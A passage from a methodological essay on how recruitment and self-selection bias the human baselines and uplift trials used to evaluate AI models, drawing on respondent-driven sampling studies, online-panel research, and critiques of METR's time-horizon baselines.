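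Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, list the assumptions behind the method:

- Participants choose at random among their contacts.
- They report accurately how many contacts they have.
- Acquaintance is mutual, so that if Ruth could invite a professor, the professor could also invite Ruth.
- Some path of acquaintances links every member of the population to every other.
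- Chains run for enough rounds, typically six or more, to outgrow the choice of seeds.
- The same person could join more than once. No real study allows this, but it matters little if the sample is a small part of the population.

The theory also assumes that everyone who receives an invitation accepts it, and in its simplest form that each participant recruits exactly one person.

### Tests on populations with known answers

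Researchers can't easily check the method on hidden populations, because nobody knows the true figures. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) therefore simulated it on 85 social networks that earlier studies had mapped. One network covered 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug users or their partners, and the other 84 covered students at American schools. They ran 10,000 simulated studies on each network, each starting from 10 seeds and stopping at 500 recruits. The simulations met almost all of the method's assumptions exactly, except that participants recruited up to three others, as in real studies.

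The estimates were right on average but varied widely from one simulated study to the next. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so 500 recruits typically gave estimates about as precise as those from a random sample of 45 or 85 people, respectively. In a review of 91 real studies, every planned sample size had assumed a design effect below 2.5. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value a median of only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools. Rohe attributes much of this shortfall to the way the intervals are calculated, which treats a branching sample as a single chain.

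Weighting made little difference to most estimates, because most traits had little relation to how many contacts a person had. It clearly helped with three traits in Colorado Springs, including being a drug dealer, that were more common among people with many contacts. Even for these traits, the design effects stayed above 10.

In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) field-tested the method on a population of 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages, for whom they already had census data. Ten initial participants each received three coupons to recruit others, and the rewards were soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar. Within 54 days the study had 927 participants, who knew 12.1 other household heads on average, compared with 9.2 in the population.

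The sample matched the population well on most characteristics. But men under 30 were 14% of the sample and 22% of the population, and the richest group was 18% of the sample and 26% of the population. Weighting did not correct these gaps, and across all characteristics it brought only 31–37% of the estimates closer to the true values. Depending on the method and sample size, 50–74% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

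Interviews suggested that this happened partly because many recruiters didn't think of a young unmarried man as the head of a household, although the researchers' definition included him. The rewards probably also appealed more to poorer men. The weights rely on the number of contacts, which has little to do with either problem. When McCreesh and colleagues instead calculated weights from the census data, 87% of the estimates for the full sample improved, but a real study of a hidden population would have no such data. The researchers conclude that respondent-driven sampling is a form of convenience sampling, though potentially a better one.

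In a follow-up, McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013) used recruiters' descriptions of the men they had offered coupons to. Adjusting for which of these men came to an interview cut the error in the estimates of socioeconomic status by 38%, but had little effect on the error in the estimates of age. That makes sense if the recruiters had never offered coupons to the younger men.

### Small expert communities

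Random choice is the least plausible assumption when the participants are experts, because people asked to suggest a good virologist will try to name one. In the example with 20 and 5 contacts, suppose this preference raises the number of skilled recruits from 80 in 100 to 90. The plain average becomes 58 and the weighted average 53.8, so weighting removes only about half the error.

Just as the Ugandan recruiters had their own idea of a household head, a participant asked for "experts" may think of professors and leave out Ruth, even if the organisers would have accepted her.

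In a small profession, it is also harder to keep the sample small relative to the population. Suppose a study of the same imaginary profession recruited every member. The plain average would be exactly right at 50, but the weights would pull the estimate down to 44, because they would correct for well-connected people being more likely to be recruited, when in fact everyone was. Statisticians have developed versions of the method for large samples, but these require an estimate of the population's size, which organisers without a membership list may not have.

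Acquaintance among experts is often one-sided. A doctoral student may know a famous professor who wouldn't recognise the student's name. *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2025) discusses an estimator that allows for one-way ties. The estimator works best when the sample is a small part of the population and the groups being compared have similar numbers of ties in each direction. A small field with a few famous experts may meet neither condition.

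The number of contacts is also hard to measure. Jazz musicians in New York, a skilled population without a complete list, reported knowing 109 others on average. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues examined 53 samples in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (2021) and found that the reported numbers were imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts. Errors at the low end can matter more, because someone who reports 2 contacts is weighted 30 times as heavily as someone who reports 60. Weighting also cannot include Ruth if she knows nobody in the circles where the invitation travels.

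None of this proves that referral inflates a human baseline. In the Colorado Springs data, 10 of the 13 traits had almost no correlation with the number of contacts, and in some professions skill might have little correlation with it too. But if well-connected specialists are also more skilled, a snowball sample will set the baseline too high. An organiser who wants to correct for this has to ask participants how many colleagues they know.

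### The case for referral

Referrals can reach people whom lists and advertisements would miss. *Effectiveness of respondent-driven sampling for recruiting drug users in New York City* (2006) starts from the idea that members of a hidden group are better than researchers at finding one another. In that study, recruitment that began with eight people produced a sample of 618 in 13 weeks. Specialists rarely need to hide, but some are hard for outsiders to identify. A colleague would know, for example, about a technician who has spent years growing a particular virus but has never published.

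Colleagues can also judge ability that doesn't show on a CV. That makes referral a reasonable way to recruit for a baseline meant to represent the best people in a field, since the preference for skilled contacts then helps the organisers. But payment affects whom people suggest. Visokay and colleagues cite research on hiring in which people made different referrals when their reward depended on how well the new worker performed. Expert marketplaces that pay for referrals may therefore get different people depending on whether they pay for a sign-up or for good work.

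Visokay and colleagues' own method still uses referral to reach people, but participants don't choose which of their contacts are recruited. Each participant lists as many contacts as possible, for a small payment per name, and the researchers draw some at random. In simulations and in an experiment with Bangladeshi garment workers during the COVID-19 pandemic, this gave less biased estimates than ordinary respondent-driven sampling. It suits people who don't mind their contacts listing them, which probably includes most virologists. Participants still tend to list people like themselves, though, so the organisers would need either seeds in both hospitals and universities or enough rounds to get from one to the other.

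## What research on online panels shows

In July 2021 Sarah Frank posted a TikTok video recommending a website called Prolific as a way to earn money. Prolific runs an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up for paid studies and choose which ones to join. Millions of people watched the video, and so many young women joined that researchers across the platform ended up with too many young women in their samples. AI researchers recruit from such panels too. With panels and other online surveys, researchers can sometimes use official figures to see exactly how wrong a self-selected sample was, a check that human baselines lack.

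### A video that changed the samples

Frank's TikTok video about Prolific led about 30,000 people to sign up, mostly women in their twenties, according to *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), an article on Prolific's site. The company had always relied on word of mouth. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* reports that Prolific started in 2014 with social media posts, campus flyers and payments for referring friends, and that most participants still hear of it from other people. Frank was in effect a seed in a referral chain, with millions of contacts instead of three recruitment coupons, and the people she recruited resembled her.

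Women's share of all responses on Prolific rose from about 50% to as much as 75% for a few days, then settled near 60%, according to figures from the company's co-founder reported in Futurism. Some studies were far more skewed. One researcher found that 91% of 300 respondents were women, and a member of Stanford's behavioural laboratory described samples that were perhaps 85% female, with an average age of about 21. *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight* explains that places in a Prolific study usually go to whoever is online when it opens, and that people pick studies by topic, pay and length. Two studies launched in the same week could therefore draw quite different people.

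According to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), the surge disrupted about 4,600 studies, roughly a third of those active at the time, but Prolific expected researchers to be able to salvage the vast majority. Prolific credited its fees back to researchers whose studies had fewer than 25% male participants. It also temporarily stopped charging extra for samples that mirror the British or American population. It let researchers exclude anyone who had joined since the video, but Charalambides warned that this could leave them with participants who were more used to taking part in studies.

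The effect of the skew depended on what a study measured. If women and men differ by 8 points on some scale, raising the share of women from 50% to 75% shifts the average by 2 points, and raising it to 91% shifts the average by about 3. Researchers could detect this skew because they routinely record gender and age. If a popular programmer had made the video, the newcomers might have been people who use AI all day, and a table of ages and genders might have looked normal.

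### Huge surveys with huge errors

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official data. The data came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which counted how many adults had received a first dose. Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest survey, the Census Bureau ran the second largest, and the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos ran the smallest.

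| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post | 4 points too high |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure, which fell within its 95% confidence intervals in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the true figure. By Meng's measure of effective sample size, its 250,000 weekly responses in April were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

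All three surveys were by invitation. Facebook invited a random selection of its users each day, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from those with a known phone number or email address, about 81% of its list. Self-selection began when people decided whether to answer. The Census Bureau sent roughly a million invitations and got 75,000 responses. Ipsos says about half of the panel members it invites respond, and it had lent tablets to members without internet access at home.

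Education explains some of the Facebook survey's error. People with no more than a high-school education were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. If vaccination rates at each education level matched those in the Census survey, this imbalance would account for about 3 of the 11 percentage points by which the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination in late March. The Census survey corrected for education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation and rural residence, which neither survey adjusted for, contributed to the errors. An AI study could be biased in the same way if interest in AI affects who joins, even if its specialists match their profession on degrees and years of experience.

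Small surveys aren't necessarily more accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure as well. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. The difference was statistically significant in 29 of them, 24 of which were too high, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. But among the eight earliest surveys, seven were too low, with a median error of only 2.6 points. The direction of one survey's error is therefore a poor guide to the direction of the next one's, even on the same question in the same country.

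### A small pool of experienced participants

Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is an older website where people do short tasks for pay, including academic experiments. Amazon advertised 500,000 registered workers. *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) estimated how many of them researchers could reach, with a method ecologists use to count fish.

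The simplest capture-recapture estimate uses two overlapping samples. In spring 2015, 9,950 MTurk workers took one survey, 3,014 took another that was open at the same time, and 1,839 took both. The first survey had therefore reached 61% of the people in the second. If it had reached the same share of all available workers, the pool contained about 16,300 people (9,950 / 0.61).

Stewart and colleagues based their main estimate on 114,460 sessions at seven laboratories, using a version of the capture-recapture method that allows for people joining and leaving the pool. They estimated that the average laboratory drew on about 7,300 people in any three months, and that half of them would leave within about seven months. Of the workers in the data, 36% had taken part at more than one laboratory. The method underestimates the size of the pool if some people are especially keen to join studies,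 because the same people appear in the samples repeatedly. But when the researchers left out the most frequent participants, their estimate for all seven laboratories combined rose only from 11,800 to 12,400.

Higher pay did not bring in a wider range of people, although larger studies did reach more people. The best-paid quarter of tasks drew on an estimated 6,200 workers and the worst-paid quarter on 8,400, perhaps because the most active workers take good offers first. Raising the fee for a human baseline may therefore just fill the places faster with the usual participants.

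Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, used records from TurkPrime, a service that helps researchers run MTurk studies, and counted at least 250,810 workers over several years. More than half of the American workers active in a given year were new. The most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of the tasks, while the 72.4% who had done fewer than 1,000 tasks completed 12.3%. Per person, the first group completed about 44 times as many tasks as the second. By comparison, network members in the example of the 1,000 specialists were 10 times as likely as outsiders to volunteer.

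Researchers helped create this imbalance by commonly admitting only workers who have completed at least 100 tasks with a 95% approval rate. This rule excludes about 35% of workers before they can choose whether to take part. Researchers use it to keep out careless people, but Robinson and colleagues found no direct evidence that it improves the data.

Experience with studies can raise participants' scores. Veteran MTurk workers do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, than less experienced people on other platforms. Some of the veterans have presumably seen the puzzles before. A human baseline built on familiar puzzles would overstate how well the general public would do, even if every participant worked honestly and alone. People who have already taken part in an experiment also tend to show a smaller effect the second time.

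### When the credentials may be false

Panels usually let researchers filter members by occupation, but the filter relies on what members report about themselves. Suppose a panel has 100,000 members, of whom 500 are doctors, and one in 200 of the others falsely claims to be a doctor because medical studies pay better. That adds 498 impostors, so about half the members listed as doctors have no medical training, even though 99.5% of the panel told the truth. The share of impostors is higher for rarer qualifications, which AI testers often want.

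In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recruited doctors on Prolific, 20 for each version of an experiment, to diagnose 30 simulated patients with advice from an AI. Each case offered four diagnoses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They discarded the data of anyone whose own diagnoses, before seeing the advice, were right only about that often, because these people might have falsified their qualifications. Without AI, the doctors diagnosed an average of 74% of cases correctly.

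Discarding the low scorers was reasonable, since a "doctor" who does no better than chance adds little to a study of medical judgment. But a low score doesn't prove fraud. A real doctor who clicks through the cases to collect the fee could score just as badly, and others could score low by bad luck. If researchers rejected everyone with 12 or fewer correct answers out of 30, they would exclude about 98% of people who were purely guessing, but also about 18% of genuine doctors whose true accuracy on these cases was 50%.

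The filter might also miss impostors who know some medicine, such as medical students, and those who look up the symptoms. Half-informed impostors would lower the average score, while those who consult a chatbot might raise it. Removing only low scorers, some of whom are real doctors, also raises the average. Without checking licences, researchers can't tell which of these errors is larger.

This evidence does not show that most panel members are dishonest. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* cites a comparison in which Prolific's participants behaved less dishonestly and failed fewer attention checks than MTurk's. However, even a few impostors could distort the results of a small group. In a group of 20, if 16 real doctors averaged 74% and four impostors averaged 25%, the group's average would be 64%.

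### Answers written with AI

Participants in online studies can usually open a chatbot in another window. This is a particular problem for AI testing, because a human baseline is meant to show what people can do without AI.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline from 424 people in Prolific's pool of "AI taskers", who have experience evaluating AI models. The questions covered scientific knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. Participants could search the internet and use AI tools, but could not rely on AI alone. Xu and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, reviewed submissions by hand and dropped four people who failed attention checks. Individual participants answered 43.5% of the main test questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

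Those precautions make it tedious to hand everything to a chatbot, but they can't reveal how much each person used one. Attention checks catch people who aren't reading, but a chatbot reads well enough to pass them. Suppose a fifth of the participants had let a model as accurate as GPT-5-mini answer everything. The other four fifths would have averaged about 37%, and the true gap between people and the model would be 32 points instead of 25. Xu and colleagues give no sign that this happened on such a scale. But chatbot answers in the human baseline would make people look more accurate than they are, and the error would grow as chatbots improve.

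In an uplift study, hidden AI use in the control group makes the AI look less helpful. If AI adds 10 points and 30% of the group that is supposed to work without it uses it anyway, that group's average rises by 3 points and the measured uplift falls to 7. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people assigned to work without AI can still use it at home. Participants who already like AI are probably the most likely to break the rule, so a sample full of enthusiasts could overstate uplift through self-selection and understate it through cheating.

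### Why a difference can be right when the level is wrong

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design and run the Facebook survey, agreed in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but argued that it was meant to track changes and compare places, and that it did this well. In late March its ranking of the states barely resembled the official one, but the states then had nearly the same vaccination rates, and a random sample would have needed about 4,000 people to rank them equally well. By early May, when the rates had spread out, the rank correlation with official figures was 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement. The survey was as accurate as a random sample of thousands of people for ranking states, but only as accurate as one of fewer than 10 for estimating the national rate.

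Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found that the Facebook survey typically overestimated the American vaccination rate by 12.8 percentage points, but erred by 0.7 points on the change from one week to the next. In India the typical errors were 39 points for the rate and 0.3 points for the weekly change. If a survey is 12 points too high in both weeks, the error cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

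The American error, however, grew from about 5 points in early February to nearly 16 in mid-May. The survey showed vaccination rising by 56 points when it had risen by 46, so it overstated the increase by about a fifth. This explains how Yang and colleagues could praise the survey's estimates of change while Bradley and colleagues criticised it for exaggerating the trend. An error of 0.7 points in the weekly change is small, but it is about a fifth of the true weekly rise of about 3.5 points. Similarly, the survey put the gap between women and men at about 5 points when it was about 7. That error was much smaller than the error in the overall rate, but still more than a quarter of the true gap.

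An error of that proportion in measured uplift could change whether a model crosses a threshold that a company has set in advance, though it wouldn't change a finding that the model helps people a lot.

### Experiments that carry over to national samples

Comparing the two groups in a randomised experiment removes shared bias more reliably than comparing vaccination rates in successive weeks. Anything that raises or lowers everybody's score equally cancels out, so bias remains only if how much people gain from the treatment is related to how likely they are to join the study.

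That bias seems to be small in many experiments. Mullinix and colleagues (2015) and Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) found that treatment effects in convenience samples often match those in national samples. Robinson and colleagues reviewed such large-scale comparisons and concluded that most experimental findings replicate on MTurk. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (2020) also accepts that MTurk samples tend to reproduce experimental results, although it is about the platform's problems with data quality. Stewart and colleagues cite replications of classic findings in psychology, economics and political science.

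This is strong evidence against dismissing a trial merely because its participants came from a panel. In much of social science, volunteers' gains apparently don't differ much from everyone else's, so a critic who says they do needs a reason to think so. The evidence doesn't justify a human baseline drawn from a panel, because a baseline measures one group's level of performance, with no second group's score to subtract from it.

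### Why skilled work with AI may be different

In a typical survey experiment, people read a short text or see a question worded in one of two ways, then give an opinion. Everyone in the treatment group gets the same material and needs little skill to understand it. The MTurk sessions that Stewart and colleagues studied had a median length of 4.4 minutes and a median payment of 35 cents. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial required people to give up a summer. Far fewer people can do that, so those who do may be more unusual.

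People who work with an AI also partly determine their own treatment, because they decide what to ask, whether to believe the answer and how to use it. Xu and colleagues tested this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, by showing people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 percentage points. On questions it had got wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The participants were lay people, and Xu and colleagues caution that the results could be very different with experts, who might recognise more of the model's mistakes.

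Trust in AI probably also affects how much doctors gain from it. When doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time if their trust in it was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Doctors who volunteer for an AI study may well trust AI more than those who don't. If so, they would benefit more from a good assistant and be harmed more by a bad one, so a panel of volunteers could overstate the uplift from a good model and understate it from a bad one.

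Comparisons between convenience samples and national samples show that ordinary people recruited online often respond to an experiment much as ordinary people elsewhere do. They don't show whether experts who do paid studies respond to AI like experts who would never sign up, which is the question that matters most for expert testing. Answering it for virologists, for example, would require data from both groups.

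## What published AI studies reveal about their human experts

Readers of an AI study usually can't contact the people who took part or those who didn't, so they have to judge how unusual the participants were from what the researchers publish, which is often very little. The *HumanVQA* audit found human baselines in 49 of 101 benchmark reports and checked those for details such as the number of participants, how researchers recruited them and the conditions they worked in. Of the 49 reports, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution, which can matter when the questions are about images. Wei and colleagues reached a similar verdict on 115 baselines, using a checklist drawn from research on measurement and AI evaluation.

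### What people who run uplift trials report

Reports of uplift trials also leave out much of how the work was done, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had run such trials for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. The interviews covered 16 trials and similar studies. Nine were published, four were under review, and the teams did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

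With 110 people in two equal groups, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of about half a standard deviation. It has the same chance of detecting a difference in benefit between enthusiasts and sceptics only if that difference is about a full standard deviation, even with equal numbers of each. So the data from a study of typical size provide little evidence about selection on gains.

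The interviewees said they accepted less representative samples to make their studies feasible. Some teams preferred a smaller, hand-picked group whose results would vary less and who would stay to the end, which makes estimates more precise but risks biasing them.

Experience with AI matters as well as subject knowledge. An interviewee at an AI company expected a novice who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that the documents companies publish about their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

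The interviewees were themselves a snowball sample. Paskov and colleagues started from a literature review, asked people for more names, and approached 53 experts, of whom 16 (30%) agreed to talk. The paper reports 32%, which would be 17 people. Thirteen of the 16 were men, 14 worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach others.

In later rounds, interviewees often named people who were already on the list. Paskov and colleagues took this as a sign that they had nearly exhausted the field, and one interviewee remarked that "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small." They may be right, but names also start to repeat when referrals stay within one group of people who know each other. The sample was mostly American and academic, which is what such referrals would produce. Company researchers may have been easy to identify but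 unable to talk about their work.

### Contacts, referrals and social media

Researchers sometimes describe one group of participants much more fully than another. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers which of their tasks they would like AI agents to take over, and AI specialists which tasks agents could already do. They recruited the workers through Prolific, LinkedIn and the freelance marketplace Upwork. They kept 1,500 of the 1,678 people who answered, after dropping occupations with fewer than ten participants. They then compared the workers' spread across economic sectors with official employment figures and found a good match.

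That check doesn't cover attitudes to AI, which probably affect the answers more than sector does. An accountant who looks for work on Upwork may feel differently about automation from one with a permanent job. But current users of AI would have been a worse sample, because the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of usage of Anthropic's Claude chatbot.

Shao and colleagues describe their 52 AI specialists by background, as PhD researchers and industry practitioners who had worked on AI agents. At least two specialists rated each task, and others reviewed it if the ratings were far apart. Agreement was 0.54 on whether AI could do a task and 0.51 on how much human involvement it would need, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even perfect agreement would not have ruled out a shared bias, because if people who build agents overrate them, two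 builders could agree on a rating that is too high.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed research team, used more than 1,000 experts to write the tasks and marking criteria. The experts came through direct registration, peer referrals and outside suppliers. About 61% belonged to China's leading research universities or elite specialist ones, and over 200 more came from well-known institutions abroad. All the experts had at least three years of practical experience. Each candidate had to pass a subject exam and complete a trial task.

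These experts decided what counted as a good answer, so the elite majority has a different effect here than it would in a human baseline. The models' average score of about 55% measures how well they met the standards of people mostly from top institutions. A lawyer in a small-town practice might have set other tasks and marked them differently. The team limited each expert to three tasks, which stops a few prolific contributors from dominating but doesn't bring in anyone new. The overall figure for elite experts doesn't show whether referrals produced that majority or whether people from top institutions were more likely to register.

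#### A study that lost a third of its researchers

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers in natural language processing through X, Slack, direct messages and conferences. Each participant spent up to three months carrying out a research idea from either a human expert or an AI model, without knowing which. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. One stopped because the assigned idea was too vague, and the rest gave personal reasons.

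The pay was $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $26 an hour for someone who worked the average of 103 hours. Participants could also keep the project and turn it into a paper, and several did. These terms suit a doctoral student who needs publications better than they suit a senior researcher at a technology company.

To guard against one kind of self-selection, Si and colleagues let participants choose their preferred topics but then assigned each person an idea at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. The groups that finished still differed in experience. The 24 people with AI ideas had a median of 11 papers and 118 citations, while the 19 with human ideas had a median of 5 papers and 36 citations. Chance can produce such a gap in small groups, and uneven dropout can widen it.

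Reviewers' ratings of how well the ideas worked fell by 1.88 points on a 10-point scale for AI ideas after people tried them, but by only 0.05 for human ideas. The people who tried the AI ideas were more experienced, which probably doesn't explain the larger drop, since their experience should have made those ideas look better. But they also spent fewer hours on the work, an average of 94 compared with 113 for the human ideas, which may have made the AI ideas look worse.

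#### From 7,000 invitations to 527 participants

Amazon's trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), has one of the fuller recruitment records. The team sought people with limited scientific training through professors and other professional contacts, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. They invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. The team checked each registrant's eligibility by hand, and the study ended with 527 usable participants.

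At most 7.5% of the people invited therefore supplied data. At that rate, Bethlehem's formula allows a bias of up to 3.5 standard deviations. The rate among eligible people was higher, because some of those invited would not have qualified, but the published totals don't show how much higher.

Gupta and colleagues asked registrants how much they had used language models and tried to spread that experience evenly across the groups. This made the groups more comparable to each other, but no more comparable to the roughly 5,000 people who never registered. The 67 experts who graded the participants' work came from a similar network. They didn't know who had used the model, so any shared outlook is unlikely to have favoured one group, though it could have raised or lowered all the grades.

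### Advertising for baseliners

People paid to set human baselines are sometimes called baseliners. METR's advertisement for them, *Contractor Software Engineers*, appeared on a job board run by a New Zealand effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about risks from AI. METR offered $100 an hour plus bonuses and explained that the work would help test whether AI models could do dangerous things.

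Readers of that job board probably care more about AI risk than most programmers do. That would bias the baseline only if programmers who care more about AI risk also tend to work faster or slower. METR also asked applicants to complete a paid sample task and did not require formal credentials, so self-taught programmers could qualify. The sample task must have raised the general level of skill among those selected, regardless of their views on AI.

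Commercial marketplaces select people differently. Mercor's advertisement for a *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks* requires at least three years' experience in machine learning, and either attendance at a top-100 university or a job at a leading technology company. Another site has reposted the advertisement with a link that anyone can use. Applying through it counts as a referral, makes the applicant's profile more visible and helps support the site. A "referred" expert may therefore be someone whose colleague vouched for them or someone who applied through such a link.

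The advertisement lists earlier work as an evaluator, red-teamer or baseliner among the relevant kinds of expertise. This could produce a small group of professional test-takers, as on MTurk. Practice seems to help. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an automated monitor rejected experts' proposals for experiments for reasons such as missing necessary details. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. According to the site that reposted Mercor's advertisement, applicants should also expect a video interview with an AI avatar, which may put off people who dislike AI.

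Mercor lets its baseliners use AI coding assistants and ChatGPT. METR forbids language models, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A baseline set under Mercor's rules shows what people can do with AI, which depends partly on how well they use it. Comparing a model with that baseline is not equivalent to comparing it with unaided experts, even if both groups went to the same universities.

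### The best of a few experts

Jaffe and Sherburn describe their 24 machine-learning researchers by employer and relevant experience but don't say how they found them. They paid the researchers to read about their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and an attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay of $119 an hour. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt was used as the standard for comparison.

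A simple model shows how much each extra recruit would raise such a yardstick. Suppose that two recruits' scores come independently from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13. The better score is half that distance above the midpoint of the two. Since the midpoint is on average equal to the pool's mean, the better of two recruits scores 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The same reasoning with more recruits requires longer calculations, which give these values:

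| Number of recruits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 |

The first few recruits raise the expected best score the most. Going from one recruit to three raises it by 0.85 standard deviations, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.33. If one problem had two attempts and another had four, the expected best score would be almost half a standard deviation higher on the second, even with equally good recruits.

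A stronger pool can raise the top score as much as a larger one. Suppose that volunteers from top laboratories average one standard deviation above their field and vary half as much. The best of three would be expected to score 1 + 0.5 × 0.85, or about 1.42 standard deviations above the field's average. That is close to the 1.54 expected from the best of ten people drawn at random from the whole field, so readers can't tell from the winning score alone which kind of sample produced it.

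Jaffe and Sherburn compare the best human attempt with an average over six runs of each model, which favours the humans. Claude Opus 5.5 would have looked even better against a typical expert. (These standard deviations don't translate directly into computing efficiency, so they can't show by how much.)

The 95% confidence interval for the model's efficiency is 1.15 to 4.37 times that of the best human attempts. It comes from resampling the problems and the models' runs but not the human attempts, so it doesn't account for the chance that another 24 experts would have done better or worse. Its lower end is already close to 1, where the model and the experts are equally efficient.

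### The dispute over METR's baselines

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated each model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Many of the human times came from an existing collection called HCAST. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 and took the geometric mean of their times on each task.

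Leaving out failures is also a form of selection, and it makes tasks that slower workers give up on look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours and a third gives up, the geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours. If the third person had kept going and finished in 10 hours, the mean would have been 4.3 hours.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that METR's human baselines came from too few people in one social network to generalise to software engineers as a whole, let alone to humans. About 140 engineers made 563 attempts for HCAST, and METR recruited them mainly "via the professional network of METR employees". After METR narrowed down the tasks and discarded failed attempts, it had around three completion times per task.

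Having few people per task causes random errors, but most of these would cancel out over the 97 HCAST tasks in the study. Suppose completion times typically differ between people by a factor of two. The average of three people could then easily be wrong by a factor of two for any one task, but it would be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Recruiting from one network could cause errors that don't cancel out, because if METR's contacts are faster than other engineers, they are probably faster on most tasks. The baseline times would then be too short, and so would the AI's estimated time horizon.

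#### Slow workers or quick guesses?

Witkin still believes the times are too long, for reasons that have little to do with the network. One is that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards them for taking longer. It also offered bonuses, but the larger one went only to the fastest person on each task.

Under the terms in METR's advertisement, baseliners have more reason to hurry when other tasks are waiting. On a task that takes people 4 hours on average, someone who finishes first in 3 hours earns $300 in pay, $200 for succeeding and $400 for being fastest, or $300 an hour. Someone who succeeds in 5 hours earns $700, or $140 an hour. That is more in total than someone who succeeds in 4 hours without being fastest would earn, but less per hour, so a baseliner with nothing else to do might not hurry.

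Epoch AI, a research group, says the same scheme may also have encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks with better expected earnings. That would lower the success rate and, because METR drops failed attempts, could make the remaining times too short.

Witkin's best evidence for inflated times is METR's own comparison of baseliners with engineers who maintained the code. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. Baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. This large effect comes from unfamiliarity with METR's code, and a random sample of the world's programmers would have been just as unfamiliar with it.

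#### METR's position

METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before the article appeared, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to interpret the human times. The baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelance contractor with little background knowledge could complete in two hours. By that definition, the maintainers are the wrong comparison, but METR's contacts may still work faster or slower than other newcomers.

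METR (2026) published a note on the time-horizon research in which one of the main authors stood by the core results but agreed that many people overstate the measurements' precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

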